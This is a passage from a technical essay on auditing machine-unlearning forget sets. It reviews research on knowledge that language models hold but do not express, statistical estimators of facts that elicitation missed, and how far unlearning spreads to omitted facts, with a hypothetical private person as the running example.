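### The gap between internal states and outputs

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They chose these relations because the answers are hard to guess and easy to mark. Each model answered every question once with its most likely tokens and 1,000 more times by random sampling, and another model marked the answers. For 64% of questions, none of these answers was the true one, so the researchers added it by hand.

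The probe was a linear classifier trained on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly, with each correct answer paired with a wrong one sampled from the same model. Training on questions the model could not answer might have taught the probe to detect whether the model knows the topic instead of which answer is right.

The probe ranked answers better than all three external scores for every model and every relation. On average, it scored 40% higher than the best external score, equivalent to 0.70 against 0.50. The gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. In every setting, the best external score came from asking the model to judge an answer, and Llama's gap was small largely because it did this well.

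For 56% of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model had never generated it. Also requiring an output probability below 0.01 lowers this figure to 7.2%.

The procedures that build forget sets are very unlikely to find these facts. An answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 samples, so most answers that never appeared were probably rarer than that. CONFS requests only five lists, and even an answer with a probability of 1 in 100 would have only a 5% chance of appearing in five attempts.

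### Objections to the classifier evidence

A classifier trained to separate correct from wrong answers may pick up on another difference between them. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had models write conclusions to logical arguments, then predicted which were correct, once from hidden states and once from ten visible features such as length and completeness. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one. When they marked a four-billion-weight model's answers strictly, the visible features reached 0.947 and the hidden states 0.818. The visible features did better because the models' wrong answers were often fragments.

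Short names leave less room for such clues, but they don't exclude them. In Gekhman and colleagues' training data, the correct answers matched the spelling in a database exactly, while the wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature, which tends to produce odder text. A probe could therefore have learned to prefer tidy names. That could have raised its scores for the true answers the researchers added by hand, which came from the same database. The correct training examples were also the model's most likely answers, so a probe that had learned to favour likely answers would have ranked a never-generated one low, which would work against their result. Adding wrong names from the same database would help to show whether tidiness affects the probe's scores.

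*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) reports that, across eight models, a readout of internal states picked the right one of several candidate answers with a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87. On control questions, whose answers the models did not know, it reached only 0.28 to 0.40, where chance is 0.25. If the form of the right answer were enough to identify it, the readout should have done well on the control questions too. It did slightly better than chance on them, which suggests that form or plausibility helps a little.

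Probes may also detect how hard a question is. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. Probes on a different model's states usually did about as well as probes on the model's own, since the models succeeded or failed together on roughly 80% of factual questions. When only one model answered correctly, probes on a model's own states had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none on mathematics. Difficulty cannot explain the gap Gekhman and colleagues found, because they compare answers to the same question. But the small advantage suggests that not every successful probe detects knowledge specific to one model.

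A more serious problem for an audit is that a strong association can look like knowledge. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that names Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because it links him with the city. They found that such errors produce internal states much like those of correct recall. On Llama 3 8B, detection methods scored only 0.48 to 0.69 at separating these errors from correct answers, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for errors without such an association. A probe might likewise favour a town where Anna Weber once gave a talk over the town where she lived.

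What probes detect inside a model also depends on wording. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, added typos to true and false statements, changed their word order or translated them, then trained and tested new probes on the altered text. The probes separated true from false statements less well as the text became less like ordinary training text, even for questions the model answered correctly. Gekhman and colleagues used only one phrasing per question to save computation, so their figures may not hold for other phrasings.

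The evidence for hidden knowledge is still fairly good. The ranking test avoids the problem of question difficulty, and *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) also found that linear probes chose the right option more often than the models did. The size of the gap is much less certain. The 9% figure comes from one kind of probe on three fairly small models.

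### Encoded facts and recalled facts

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem without looking inside the model. Its benchmark, WikiProfile, has ten questions on each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The study samples eight responses per question from each of 13 models. A question's grade $g(q)$ is the share of correct responses among those that are clearly correct or incorrect.

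A model *encodes* a fact if it can reproduce it in a setting like the one in which it probably learned it. One task gives the model the source text up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words, and asks it to continue. Another gives the same text but replaces the last sentence with a question. If $E_f$ is the set of these two tasks, the model encodes the fact $f$ when

$$\exists\, q \in E_f : g(q) > 0.5.$$

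A model *knows* a fact if it can answer questions about it without that text. The set $Q_f$ contains four questions, two in each direction with different wording, and the model must pass them all:

$$\forall\, q \in Q_f : g(q) > 0.5.$$

Calderon and colleagues use the example of the rock band Oasis, which played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A direct question asks where Oasis first played, and a reversed question asks which band first played at the Boardwalk. Suppose a model completes the article correctly eight times out of eight and answers both direct questions correctly seven times, but the reversed ones only three times. Calderon and colleagues call this a recall failure, because the model encodes the fact but does not know it.

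The strongest models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but without thinking (generating intermediate reasoning before the answer) they could not recall 25 to 33% of them. Missing knowledge accounted for more of the failures in smaller models. The version of Gemma 3 with one billion weights failed to encode 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the version with 27 billion. The share of facts that Gemma 3 encoded but could not recall grew with size.

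These figures do not measure the share of facts that a forget set would miss. The definitions widen the gap, since passing one of two tasks is enough for encoding, while knowing requires passing all four. A model that passed each question with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, would know only 66% of the facts. The threshold also matters, since the Oasis model answers the reversed questions correctly three times out of eight, and anyone who collected all its answers would find the fact. But WikiProfile has specific questions about each fact, whereas someone building a forget set often doesn't know which questions to ask.

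### Rare facts and reversed questions

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-visited fifth. Rarity reduced Gemini 3 Pro's recall of facts much more than its encoding of them. The model encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones.

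Similarly, when a question reverses the order of the source text, models often fail to produce answers they can recognize. GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question followed the order of the source text and 74% when it was reversed. But when Calderon and colleagues offered four options to choose from, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones. Earlier researchers had called the drop in recall the reversal curse and often took it to mean that a model trained on "A is B" does not learn the link from B to A.

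Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall of a fact depends on how closely the question resembles the conditions in which the model learned it. A popular fact probably appears in many documents, stated in both directions and in varied contexts, so most questions about it resemble something in the training text. A rare fact may have appeared in only one. Minor changes in phrasing don't seem to matter, since recall was no better for questions close to the source's wording than for natural rewordings in any of 104 statistical tests.

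Both weaknesses affect private people. Even the rare facts in WikiProfile come from Wikipedia, while Anna Weber's address may have appeared on a single page. Because the request concerns her, most questions start from her name. If the only source is a list of buildings that gives each address before the tenants' names, "Where did Anna Weber live?" is a reversed question. When a procedure always starts from the name, as CONFS does, every question about a fact from such a document is in the harder direction.

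### Recovering facts by thinking

In models designed to think before answering, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that the model encoded but could not recall directly, compared with 5 to 20% of the facts it had not encoded. Because each fact takes a single step to state, Calderon and colleagues argue that thinking mostly helps the model retrieve stored facts rather than work out new ones. The gains were largest where direct recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, thinking raised recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. For GPT-5, it reduced the gap between direct and reversed questions from nine points to two.

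Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, also found that reasoning brings out answers to simple factual questions that are otherwise practically unreachable. But when a model invents facts while reasoning, its final answer is more likely to be wrong, so longer reasoning also adds false material. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models do not use their best reasoning for recall by default and that training can improve it, so turning on reasoning may not be enough to bring out what a model knows.

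Training can raise direct recall too. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to raise Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on one set of factual questions from 30.15% to 46.39%. On SimpleQA, accuracy fell from 5.43% to 4.74%. The original model did not produce many of the facts in the first set when prompted, but the scores alone do not show how many of them it already held.

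### Supplying the first token

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested how small a hint can restore a fact. They started the model's reply with the first token of the true answer and let the model continue. When the answer had at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors of 16 open models. The share did not shrink with model size, and was 40 to 50% for the models with 70 and 72 billion weights. Starting with a random token instead lowered accuracy.

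A first token also gives away part of the answer. Someone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" can guess Paris without knowing it. Sok and colleagues therefore paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two cities, and tested each question with its own answer's first token and with its partner's. They limited the main comparison to first tokens that the model had rated about equally likely and that were not among its top candidates. If the token helped only by narrowing the guess, the model should be equally confident in continuing from either one. The four models they tested were more confident after the correct token in 60 to 67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. The effect is modest, but it suggests that part of the improvement came from stored knowledge.

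Models can produce many of these facts without the hint. Of the errors that Llama 3.1 8B corrected when given the first token, 77% had at least one correct answer in 16 reasoning attempts, compared with 59% of all its errors. But picking out the correct attempt required knowing the true answer. Having the model try 36 possible first characters and choose by its own score helped little, because it usually gave the highest score to the start of its original wrong answer.

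### Hidden inside or waiting for the right context

Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may bring out knowledge that seems accessible only through a model's internals. Gekhman and colleagues' results partly support this. Asking a model whether a candidate answer is correct is a different prompt, and it revealed more knowledge than the probabilities of generating the answers did. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) also found that models often give the correct concept a substantial probability just before they answer wrongly.

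Villuri and colleagues argue that most hidden knowledge is visible in the output probabilities. They asked a model with 0.6 billion weights whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises, and it answered yes every time, although half did not follow. A probe of its internal states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964. The difference between the model's output scores for "yes" and "no" did nearly as well, at 0.887, but the model never answered "no" because the score for "yes" was always higher. Requiring a larger difference before counting an answer as "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without access to internal states. In a model with eight billion weights, the probe's AUC was only 0.008 higher than that of the output scores.

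This explanation doesn't carry over directly to the gap Gekhman and colleagues reported, because they compare the order of scores, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the order. Their external scores already include the model's probability of judging an answer correct, which is close to Villuri and colleagues' measure, and the probe still did better than those scores. The results may differ because Villuri and colleagues tested logic puzzles, while Gekhman and colleagues tested obscure facts.

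A decisive test would use the 9% of questions whose answers the probe ranked first but the model never generated, and prompt the model with the text that precedes each answer in a source document. If the model then produced most of the answers, that would show that the right context is enough to elicit them. Neither group ran this test, and the two groups used different facts and mostly different model sizes. Both accounts could be true, because a model could hold information in its internal states and output it only under the right prompt. In either case, the fact is in the weights and removal has to deal with it. The disagreement affects who could extract the fact, because reading internal states requires the weights, while anyone with access to the model can try a better prompt.

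### What this means for an auditor

The strongest demonstrations of unexpressed knowledge use the answer or its source. Gekhman and colleagues add the true answer to the candidates, Calderon and colleagues use the page the answer came from, and Sok and colleagues supply the answer's first token. They can do this because they chose the facts from public sources. An auditor acting for Anna Weber may have only Weber's own list of details.

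These methods transfer reasonably well to facts on that list. If the weights are public, the auditor can mix her true former address with 20 invented ones and see whether a probe ranks it first, which would happen by chance about once in 21 attempts. One result is weak evidence, but several across different facts would be convincing. If she has an old newspaper profile of herself, the auditor can cut it off before each detail and have the model continue. She may not remember the address when she writes her list, so the auditor could find more facts to test by also asking her for old documents.

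A fact that nobody has listed is much harder to find. The auditor could have a probe rank every town in Austria as a possible former home, but some town will always come first, whether or not the model knows anything. Without the true answer, the auditor can't tell knowledge from a guess or a loose association. The encoding test fails because writing the opening of the right document requires knowing that the document exists and roughly what it contains.

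An auditor who doesn't know the answer in advance can still turn thinking on, sample many more than five times, and ask questions that start from places, employers and events as well as from the name. They can also stop allowing the model to say it doesn't know. In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) blocked the word "unsure" in models that had been allowed to use it. On questions about well-known subjects, this raised Llama 3 70B's share of correct answers from 11.2% to 23.0%, although several other models gained only a percentage point or two. CONFS may also miss facts because it accepts UNKNOWN as a reply.

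All these measures also produce more invented answers, and the consistency check in CONFS would probably discard both these and true answers that the model rarely produces. An auditor can keep doubtful answers in a separate list for testing, where a false entry does much less harm than in a forget set.

An address that a model produces only when prompted with text from its source page can still be a risk. When the model thinks before answering, it produces many such facts in response to a plain question. Someone may also have only the beginning of the page, which doesn't include the address, for instance from a search preview saved before the site took the page down. They could then prompt the model with that text to get the address.

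## Estimating what the forget set missed

An auditor can often estimate how many facts a forget set lacks, even without being able to list them. Ecologists do something similar when they trap some of the species in a forest and estimate how many they missed. Their methods work for language models if the auditor treats each distinct fact as a species and each appearance of it in the model's answers as a sighting.

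### Facts that appear only once or twice

If almost every fact has come up many times, more prompting will probably find little that is new. If many facts have come up only once, there are probably others just as rare that have not come up yet.

Suppose an auditor asks a model about a well-documented person in 50 separate runs. The answers mention facts 3,000 times in total, counting each fact at most once per run, and contain 300 distinct facts. Of these, 60 appear in only one run and 20 in exactly two. The Good–Turing estimate, which Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, analyse and try to improve, gives the chance that the next mention will be of a new fact:

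$$\frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{60}{3000} = 2\%,$$

where $f_1$ is the number of facts that appeared once and $n$ is the number of mentions. The formula is hard to beat. Lee and Böhme used a genetic algorithm to search for better ones, and those it found still had about 80% of the Good–Turing estimate's mean squared error.

It would be a mistake to conclude that the forget set is 98% complete. Common facts take up most of the mentions, so a large number of rare facts can share the remaining 2%. Chao's estimate addresses the number of missing facts directly. *Richness estimation with species identity error* (2020) uses it as a lower bound for data that record only whether each species appeared in a sample. With $f_2$ for the number of facts that appeared twice, the estimated number of unseen facts is at least

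$$\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2} = \frac{60^2}{2 \times 20} = 90.$$

The total is then at least 390, and the forget set covers at most 77% of it.

To see why this is a lower bound, let $\lambda_j$ be the average number of times that fact $j$ would appear in 50 runs. If appearances are independent and fairly rare, the expected number of facts that appear exactly $i$ times is

$$F_i = \sum_j e^{-\lambda_j}\frac{\lambda_j^i}{i!}.$$

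The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $F_1^2 \le 2F_0F_2$, so $F_0$, the expected number of unseen facts, is at least $F_1^2/(2F_2)$. It equals this bound only if every fact is equally easy to bring out. In practice some facts are much easier to bring out than others, so the true number is probably higher than 90.

Invented answers inflate the estimate because many of them appear only once. If 30 of the 60 facts that appeared once were inventions, the correct estimate would be 22.5 instead of 90. *Species richness estimation with high diversity but spurious singletons* (2016) simulated this problem by doubling the number of species seen once, which raised the typical error of a Chao estimate from 6 to 264.

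The consistency check in CONFS doesn't solve this, because it can discard true rare facts along with invented ones. If it removed all 60, the estimate would fall to zero and the forget set would look complete. The auditor can report the estimate from both before and after the check.

### Predicting what more prompting would find

Unlike Chao's formula, the Good–Toulmin formula indicates how much more prompting it would take to find the missing facts. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) illustrates it with the naturalist Alexander Corbet, who had spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya and wanted to know how many new species another two years would bring. He had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on. The formula alternately adds and subtracts these counts, giving an estimate of 118 − 74 + 44 − … = 75 new species.

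For $t$ times as much additional prompting, the formula is

$$\hat U(t) = -\sum_{i \ge 1} (-t)^i f_i.$$

It works well up to $t = 1$. At $t = 3$, the weights are already 3, −9, 27 and −81, so small chance differences in the counts swamp the result. A smoothed version multiplies each weight by a probability that shrinks as $i$ grows:

$$\hat U(t) = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} (-t)^i \,\Pr\!\left[\mathrm{Bin}\!\left(k, \tfrac{1}{t+1}\right) \ge i\right] f_i,$$

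where $\mathrm{Bin}(k,p)$ is the number of successes in $k$ trials that each succeed with probability $p$, and $k$ is a cutoff that the user chooses. Orlitsky and colleagues proved that smoothed estimates of this kind can be accurate for values of $t$ up to roughly the logarithm of the sample size, and that no method can go much further for every possible distribution.

Predictions beyond that range need an extra assumption. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, assumes that the frequencies of rare items follow a power law, which gives

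$$\hat U(t) = S\left[(1+t)^{f_1/S} - 1\right],$$

where $S$ is the number of distinct items found so far. Both formulas can be applied to the example with 300 facts. Suppose that 12 facts appeared three times, nine appeared four times, seven appeared five times and six appeared six times, and that $k = 6$.

| Additional prompting | New facts, smoothed formula | New facts, power law |
|---|---|---|
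| Same amount again ($t = 1$) | 47 | 45 |
| Three times as much ($t = 3$) | 98 | 96 |
| 100 times as much ($t = 100$) | 195 | 455 |

The two formulas agree closely at small $t$, but at $t = 100$ one predicts more than twice as many new facts as the other, and we cannot tell from the counts which is right. The smoothed estimate at $t = 100$ is also sensitive to small changes in the counts. If 25 facts rather than 20 had appeared twice, it would fall from 195 to 124.

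### KnowSum

*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) applies the smoothed formula to language models in a procedure called KnowSum. KnowSum queries a model many times, removes answers that an outside source does not confirm, merges different names for the same item, counts how often each item appeared, and extrapolates from the counts.

In the main experiment, nine models were asked to list mathematical theorems, 20 at a time in 30,000 queries, and human diseases, 50 at a time in 3,000 queries. The theorems were checked against Wikipedia and two mathematical databases, and the diseases against a medical catalogue. The share seen is the number of items found divided by the estimated total at $t = 100$.

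| Model | Theorems found | Estimated total | Share seen | Diseases found | Estimated total | Share seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 0.59 | 589 | 1,096 | 0.54 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 0.82 | 523 | 706 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 0.84 | 1,777 | 7,564 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 0.78 | 1,374 | 3,002 | 0.46 |
| Mistral 7B | 753 | 1,194 | 0.63 | 859 | 1,276 | 0.67 |
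| Qwen2.5 7B | 444 | 1,162 | 0.38 | 763 | 763 | 1.00 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 0.60 | 213 | 686 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 0.61 | 193 | 752 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 0.19 | 298 | 306 | 0.97 |

The paper's introduction states that models typically express 20–50% of their estimated knowledge. The range in this table is much wider, from 19% to 100%. Li, Xin and colleagues also counted a broader set of mathematical concepts and a narrower set of diseases, and only 14 of the 36 resulting shares lie between 20% and 50%. The shares were lower, at 10–15%, in a test of biomedical question answering that counted subject keywords. An auditor therefore has to estimate the share for the model and subject at hand rather than use a typical figure from KnowSum.

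The method predicts well for small $t$. Li, Xin and colleagues hid a half, two-thirds or three-quarters of the responses, and their predictions of how many new theorems the hidden part contained closely matched the true numbers. But these tests cover only $t = 1$ to $t = 3$, while the totals in the table use $t = 100$. Some of those totals are impossible. The estimates for Mistral 7B are 1,723 diseases of particular parts of the body but only 1,276 diseases of all kinds, and those for DeepSeek-V3 are 241 theorems but only 203 mathematical concepts of all kinds, theorems included.

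Li, Xin and colleagues chose $t = 100$ because the estimates levelled off at around $t = 80$. However, the smoothed formula levels off for any data, even if the model could still output many more facts. With $k = 6$, its weights approach fixed values of 6, −15, 20, −15, 6 and −1 as $t$ grows.

The estimated totals also rose when the prompt had clearer instructions or requested more items at a time. Rewording the prompt does not change how many theorems the model knows, so the estimate must measure how many a particular way of prompting can elicit.

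### Comparing two separate elicitations

Another approach is to elicit facts twice, in different ways, and look at the overlap. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains the method, called capture–recapture. Biologists catch and tag some animals, then catch a second group and count the tags. Other researchers have used the same idea to estimate the number of faults in software. If the two elicitations find $n_1$ and $n_2$ facts and share $n_{12}$, the simplest estimate of the total is

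$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{n_{12}}.$$

Suppose one elicitation finds 200 facts, another finds 150, and 100 facts appear in both. The second found half of the facts that the first did. If it was just as likely to find any other fact, its 150 facts are also half of the total, so the total is 300. Together the two found 250 distinct facts, so both missed 50.

This reasoning fails if both elicitations tend to find the same facts. Suppose the model holds 600 facts, but both sets of prompts start from the person's name, and 300 of the facts can't be elicited that way. The first elicitation finds each of the other 300 with probability two-thirds, and the second with probability one-half. On average, the first finds 200 facts and the second finds 150, with 100 in common, as before. The estimate is still 300, so the auditor reports 50 missing facts when 350 are missing.

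In general, let $p_j$ and $q_j$ be the chances that the first and second elicitations find fact $j$, with averages $\bar p$ and $\bar q$. For a large number of facts $N$,

$$\hat N \approx N\,\frac{\bar p\,\bar q}{\bar p\,\bar q + \mathrm{cov}(p,q)}.$$

If facts that are easy to find with one elicitation are also easy to find with the other, the covariance is positive and the estimate is too low. Running the same prompts twice makes $p_j$ and $q_j$ equal, so the estimate is too low unless every fact is equally easy to find.

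*Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2025) measured the overlap between repeated elicitations. Its program prompts GPT-4.1-mini for facts about a starting entity, then for facts about each new entity in the answer, and continues until no new ones appear. Ten runs on ancient Babylon with identical settings found an average of 1,670 entities each. All ten reached the point where no new entities appeared, but typically only 58% of the entities in one run had a close match in another. A run can therefore stop finding new entities and still have missed many.

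The estimate also depends on the rule for matching facts. The 58% overlap implies a total of about 2,860 entities. If only identical names count as matches, two runs share about a third of the entities that either one found, and the implied total rises to about 3,360. The estimate rises when the rule misses true matches and falls when the runs use similar prompts.

Changing the starting entity or the temperature left the overlap almost the same, so these changes probably do little to make a second elicitation independent of the first. Changing the language lowered the overlap to 22%, but part of that drop occurred because names are hard to match across languages. Popular entities recurred much more often than obscure ones, and this kind of variation makes the estimate too low.

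A second elicitation would be better if its prompts started from places, employers and events instead of Anna Weber's name, and if someone who had not seen the first list wrote them.

### Facts that never enter the counts

Frequency counts and overlaps both estimate what more prompting of the same kind would reveal. Suppose the model in the 50-run example also holds 1,000 facts that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing in a run. Together, they would add an average of half a fact to the counts, so the estimates would hardly change. The estimates would likewise miss the correct answers that Gekhman and colleagues never saw in 1,000 samples.

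Eriksson separates the question of how many species exist from the question of how many a further search will find. Orlitsky and colleagues note that statisticians have to assume a known minimum probability for every item to answer the first question. A language model has no natural minimum. When it samples from its full range of tokens, every possible address has some small chance of appearing, so endless sampling would eventually produce every address, true or false.

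Facts can also stay hidden as a group. Eriksson gives the example of animals that all live in one cave, so that an expedition finds either all of them or none. No estimate based on the animals found elsewhere can show how many are in the cave. In the Babylon experiment, seven facts about an entity called the Celestial Bull appeared in two of the ten runs, and the other eight runs contained nothing about it. Giordano and Razniewski found that a run often missed entities because it had missed the entity that would have led to them. If everything a model knows about Anna Weber's tenancy comes from one court record, missing a single question could hide all of it.

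### Planted facts and outside lists

An auditor can avoid this problem by testing the elicitation on facts chosen in advance. One way is to train a copy of the model on documents about invented people, run the usual elicitation on the copy, and count how many of the planted facts it finds. The TOFU test in which CONFS recovered 0.378 of the known pairs is a check of this kind. If the elicitation finds 38 of 100 planted facts, coverage is 38%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 29% to 48%. If it has also found 300 genuine facts about the real target, and coverage is the same for them, the model holds about 790 such facts.

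That last step assumes that planted facts are as hard to bring out as real ones. They are probably easier if the auditor trains the model on them repeatedly in question-and-answer form. It would be more realistic to plant some facts in many documents and others in only one, and to put some addresses before the residents' names. The auditor should then report coverage for each group. Finding 45 of 50 widely repeated facts but only 5 of 50 that appeared once gives an average coverage of 50%, which is far too optimistic for a private person's old address.

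The other way is to use a list that had no part in the prompting. Suppose Anna Weber lists 40 details from her own papers, and the auditor hides the list from whoever writes the prompts. After the forget set is finished, the auditor tests the model on each detail and finds that it holds 25. If the forget set contains 15 of those 25, the estimated coverage is 60%, with a 95% interval of roughly 41% to 77%. Even if the forget set contained all 25, a miss rate of up to 11% would be compatible with the result at the 95% level.

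This estimate of the forget set's coverage can still be too high because people tend to list prominent facts, which a forget set is more likely to contain. Testing the model only with plain questions can also inflate the estimate, since they miss details that the model has stored but can't recall. The forget set is most likely to lack those details, so the auditor should also use probes or have the model continue the original documents.

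### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on what the auditor can obtain:

1. **Only the model's answers.** Run the elicitation at least 20 times in fresh conversations and count how many runs contain each fact. Calculate Chao's lower bound with and without the doubtful answers. Use the smoothed formula only for up to about three times as much prompting, and first check it by predicting the contents of some hidden runs.
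2. **Time for a second elicitation.** Have another person write prompts with different starting points. Check by hand a sample of the facts that seem to have no match, then calculate the two-sample estimate. Once inventions and missed matches are out of the way, both this estimate and Chao's tend to be too low, so use the larger total.
3. **The person's own documents.** Set aside a list of details before prompting begins and measure how many of those the model holds are in the forget set. This is better evidence than either estimate because it can reveal facts that the prompts never reach.
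4. **The model's weights.** Use probes to improve the test of which listed details the model holds. If there is enough computing power to train a copy, plant facts of varying rarity as well, especially when the person's list is short.

If the methods disagree, the auditor should use the lowest coverage figure in any final claim about removal and add the unmatched details from the person's list to the forget set before unlearning begins. Those details can no longer be used to test coverage, so a second measurement needs a new list.

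## Whether unlearning reaches facts left out of the forget set

An incomplete forget set is a problem only if unlearning affects nothing outside it. If removing Anna Weber's home town and employer also removed her former address, a short list of facts would be enough, and nobody would need to estimate what was missing. The evidence on this is mixed. Unlearning some facts about a person seems to leave the others in place, but unlearning a small sample of text about biosecurity can lower a model's scores across the whole subject.

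### Omitted facts about the same person

Kim and colleagues tested this in the same TOFU experiment that showed the harm from invented answers. The forget set contained five of the ten facts that the model had learned about each of 20 authors and omitted the other five. The table shows how the average probability of the correct answers changed during gradient ascent without a retain set.

| Step | Requested facts | Omitted facts, same authors | Facts about the other 180 authors |
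|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| 12 | 0.921 | 0.993 | 0.991 |
| 24 | 0.650 | 0.901 | 0.888 |
| 36 | 0.442 | 0.740 | 0.749 |
| 48 | 0.327 | 0.637 | 0.669 |
| 60 | 0.312 | 0.624 | 0.658 |

The omitted facts fell from 0.996 to 0.624, but facts about the other 180 authors fell almost as far, to 0.658. Most of the drop is therefore general damage to the model rather than forgetting that spread from one fact about an author to another.

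The requested facts ended 0.346 below the facts about other authors, and the omitted facts ended only 0.034 below them. At most about a tenth of the targeted effect therefore reached the omitted facts. Even that may be noise, since Kim and colleagues do not report how much this experiment's results vary by chance, and after 24 steps the omitted facts were slightly more probable than those about other authors. The overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones shows the same pattern, with final scores of 0.424 for requested facts, 0.631 for omitted facts and 0.640 for facts about other authors.

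### Why the omitted facts fare no worse than unrelated ones

The approximation used earlier for invented answers also applies here. If $g_F$ is the direction that most quickly raises the loss on the forget set, one small step of size $\eta$ changes the loss on any other set of facts $D$ by about

$$\Delta L(D) \approx \eta \langle g_F, g_D \rangle.$$

An inner product close to zero means that the step hardly affects those facts.

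To separate targeted forgetting from general damage, Kim and colleagues subtract the change on the other authors. With $O$ for the omitted facts and $R$ for the facts about other authors, this gives

$$E_{\text{requested}} \approx \eta\left(\lVert g_F \rVert^2 - \langle g_F, g_R \rangle\right), \qquad E_{\text{omitted}} \approx \eta\left(\langle g_F, g_O \rangle - \langle g_F, g_R \rangle\right).$$

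The effect on the requested facts contains the inner product of $g_F$ with itself, which is always positive. The effect on the omitted facts is positive only if their direction overlaps with $g_F$ more than the direction for unrelated authors does. When Kim and colleagues recomputed both effects at every step, the effect on the requested facts rose sharply while that on the omitted facts stayed near zero.

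For the CONFS forget set, the calculated effect as a share of $\eta\lVert g_F \rVert^2$ was 0.97 on the requested facts and 0.00 on the omitted ones. A first step on this set would raise the loss on omitted facts, and on unrelated authors, by only about 3% as much as on requested facts.

These measurements don't explain why two facts about the same author overlap so little. A plausible reason is that the loss depends on each answer's exact words. Making "Taipei" less likely after a question about an author's birthplace changes how the model gets from her name and the idea of a birthplace to a city, but doesn't necessarily change how it gets from her name to her father's profession. The features the two answers share, such as the usual phrasing of a TOFU answer, also appear in answers about every other author.

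Facts about real people may be more closely connected than the facts in this experiment, which the model learned each from a separate question and answer. A newspaper profile might give Anna Weber's employer and work address in one sentence. The step-by-step results also come from one method on one model, Llama 2 7B.

### Damage that fades with distance

In other experiments, the effects of unlearning did spread. In *PREUNLEARN*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) sorted passages from Wikipedia into ten subjects and built 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. They used three methods to unlearn each set separately from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They then measured how much perplexity rose on the forget set, on other passages about the same subject, and on passages about other subjects.

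Gradient ascent on Llama raised perplexity by average factors of 5.20, 3.80 and 2.42 respectively. The order was the same for every model and method, but the size of the effect varied. On the forget set, gradient ascent raised Qwen's perplexity by a factor of 12.85. Negative preference optimization and UNDIAL, which trains a model to imitate its own outputs with the unwanted tokens made less likely, raised it by factors of only 1.05 to 1.65.

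Perplexity depends on every word of a passage, so it rises when a model gets worse at a subject's vocabulary or style as well as when it loses facts. The factor of 3.80 on passages outside the forget set may therefore not contradict the result for the invented authors, though it seems to. To separate these effects, Su and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions from the passages and tested the Llama models that had undergone gradient ascent on them.

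| Source of the questions | Rise in perplexity | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 times | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Same subject | 3.49 times | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| Other subjects | 2.31 times | 59.0% | 56.2% |

Accuracy fell by 9.3 points on the forget set, 3.6 on the same subject and 2.9 on other subjects. If the loss on other subjects is general damage, the forget set lost a further 6.4 points and the same subject only 0.7, so again about a tenth of the targeted effect spread. The same calculation with the logarithm of perplexity gives more than half. Unlearning made text on the same subject much harder for the model to predict but, apart from the general loss, hardly reduced the number of questions it could answer. This check covers only one model and one method.

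Su and colleagues also trained a statistical model to predict the damage before unlearning. The best single predictor was the distance in meaning between the forget set and the text at risk, which mattered more than any property of either text alone. The accuracy of the predictions is less clear. For UNDIAL, the reported rank correlations between predicted and actual damage are 0.86 to 0.90 on subjects left out of the training, but a separate comparison on Llama gives 0.59 for what appears to be the same test. Even rough predictions could help an auditor decide which neighbouring subjects to protect and check, though they can't show that an omitted fact is gone.

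### Suppressing a whole field from a small sample

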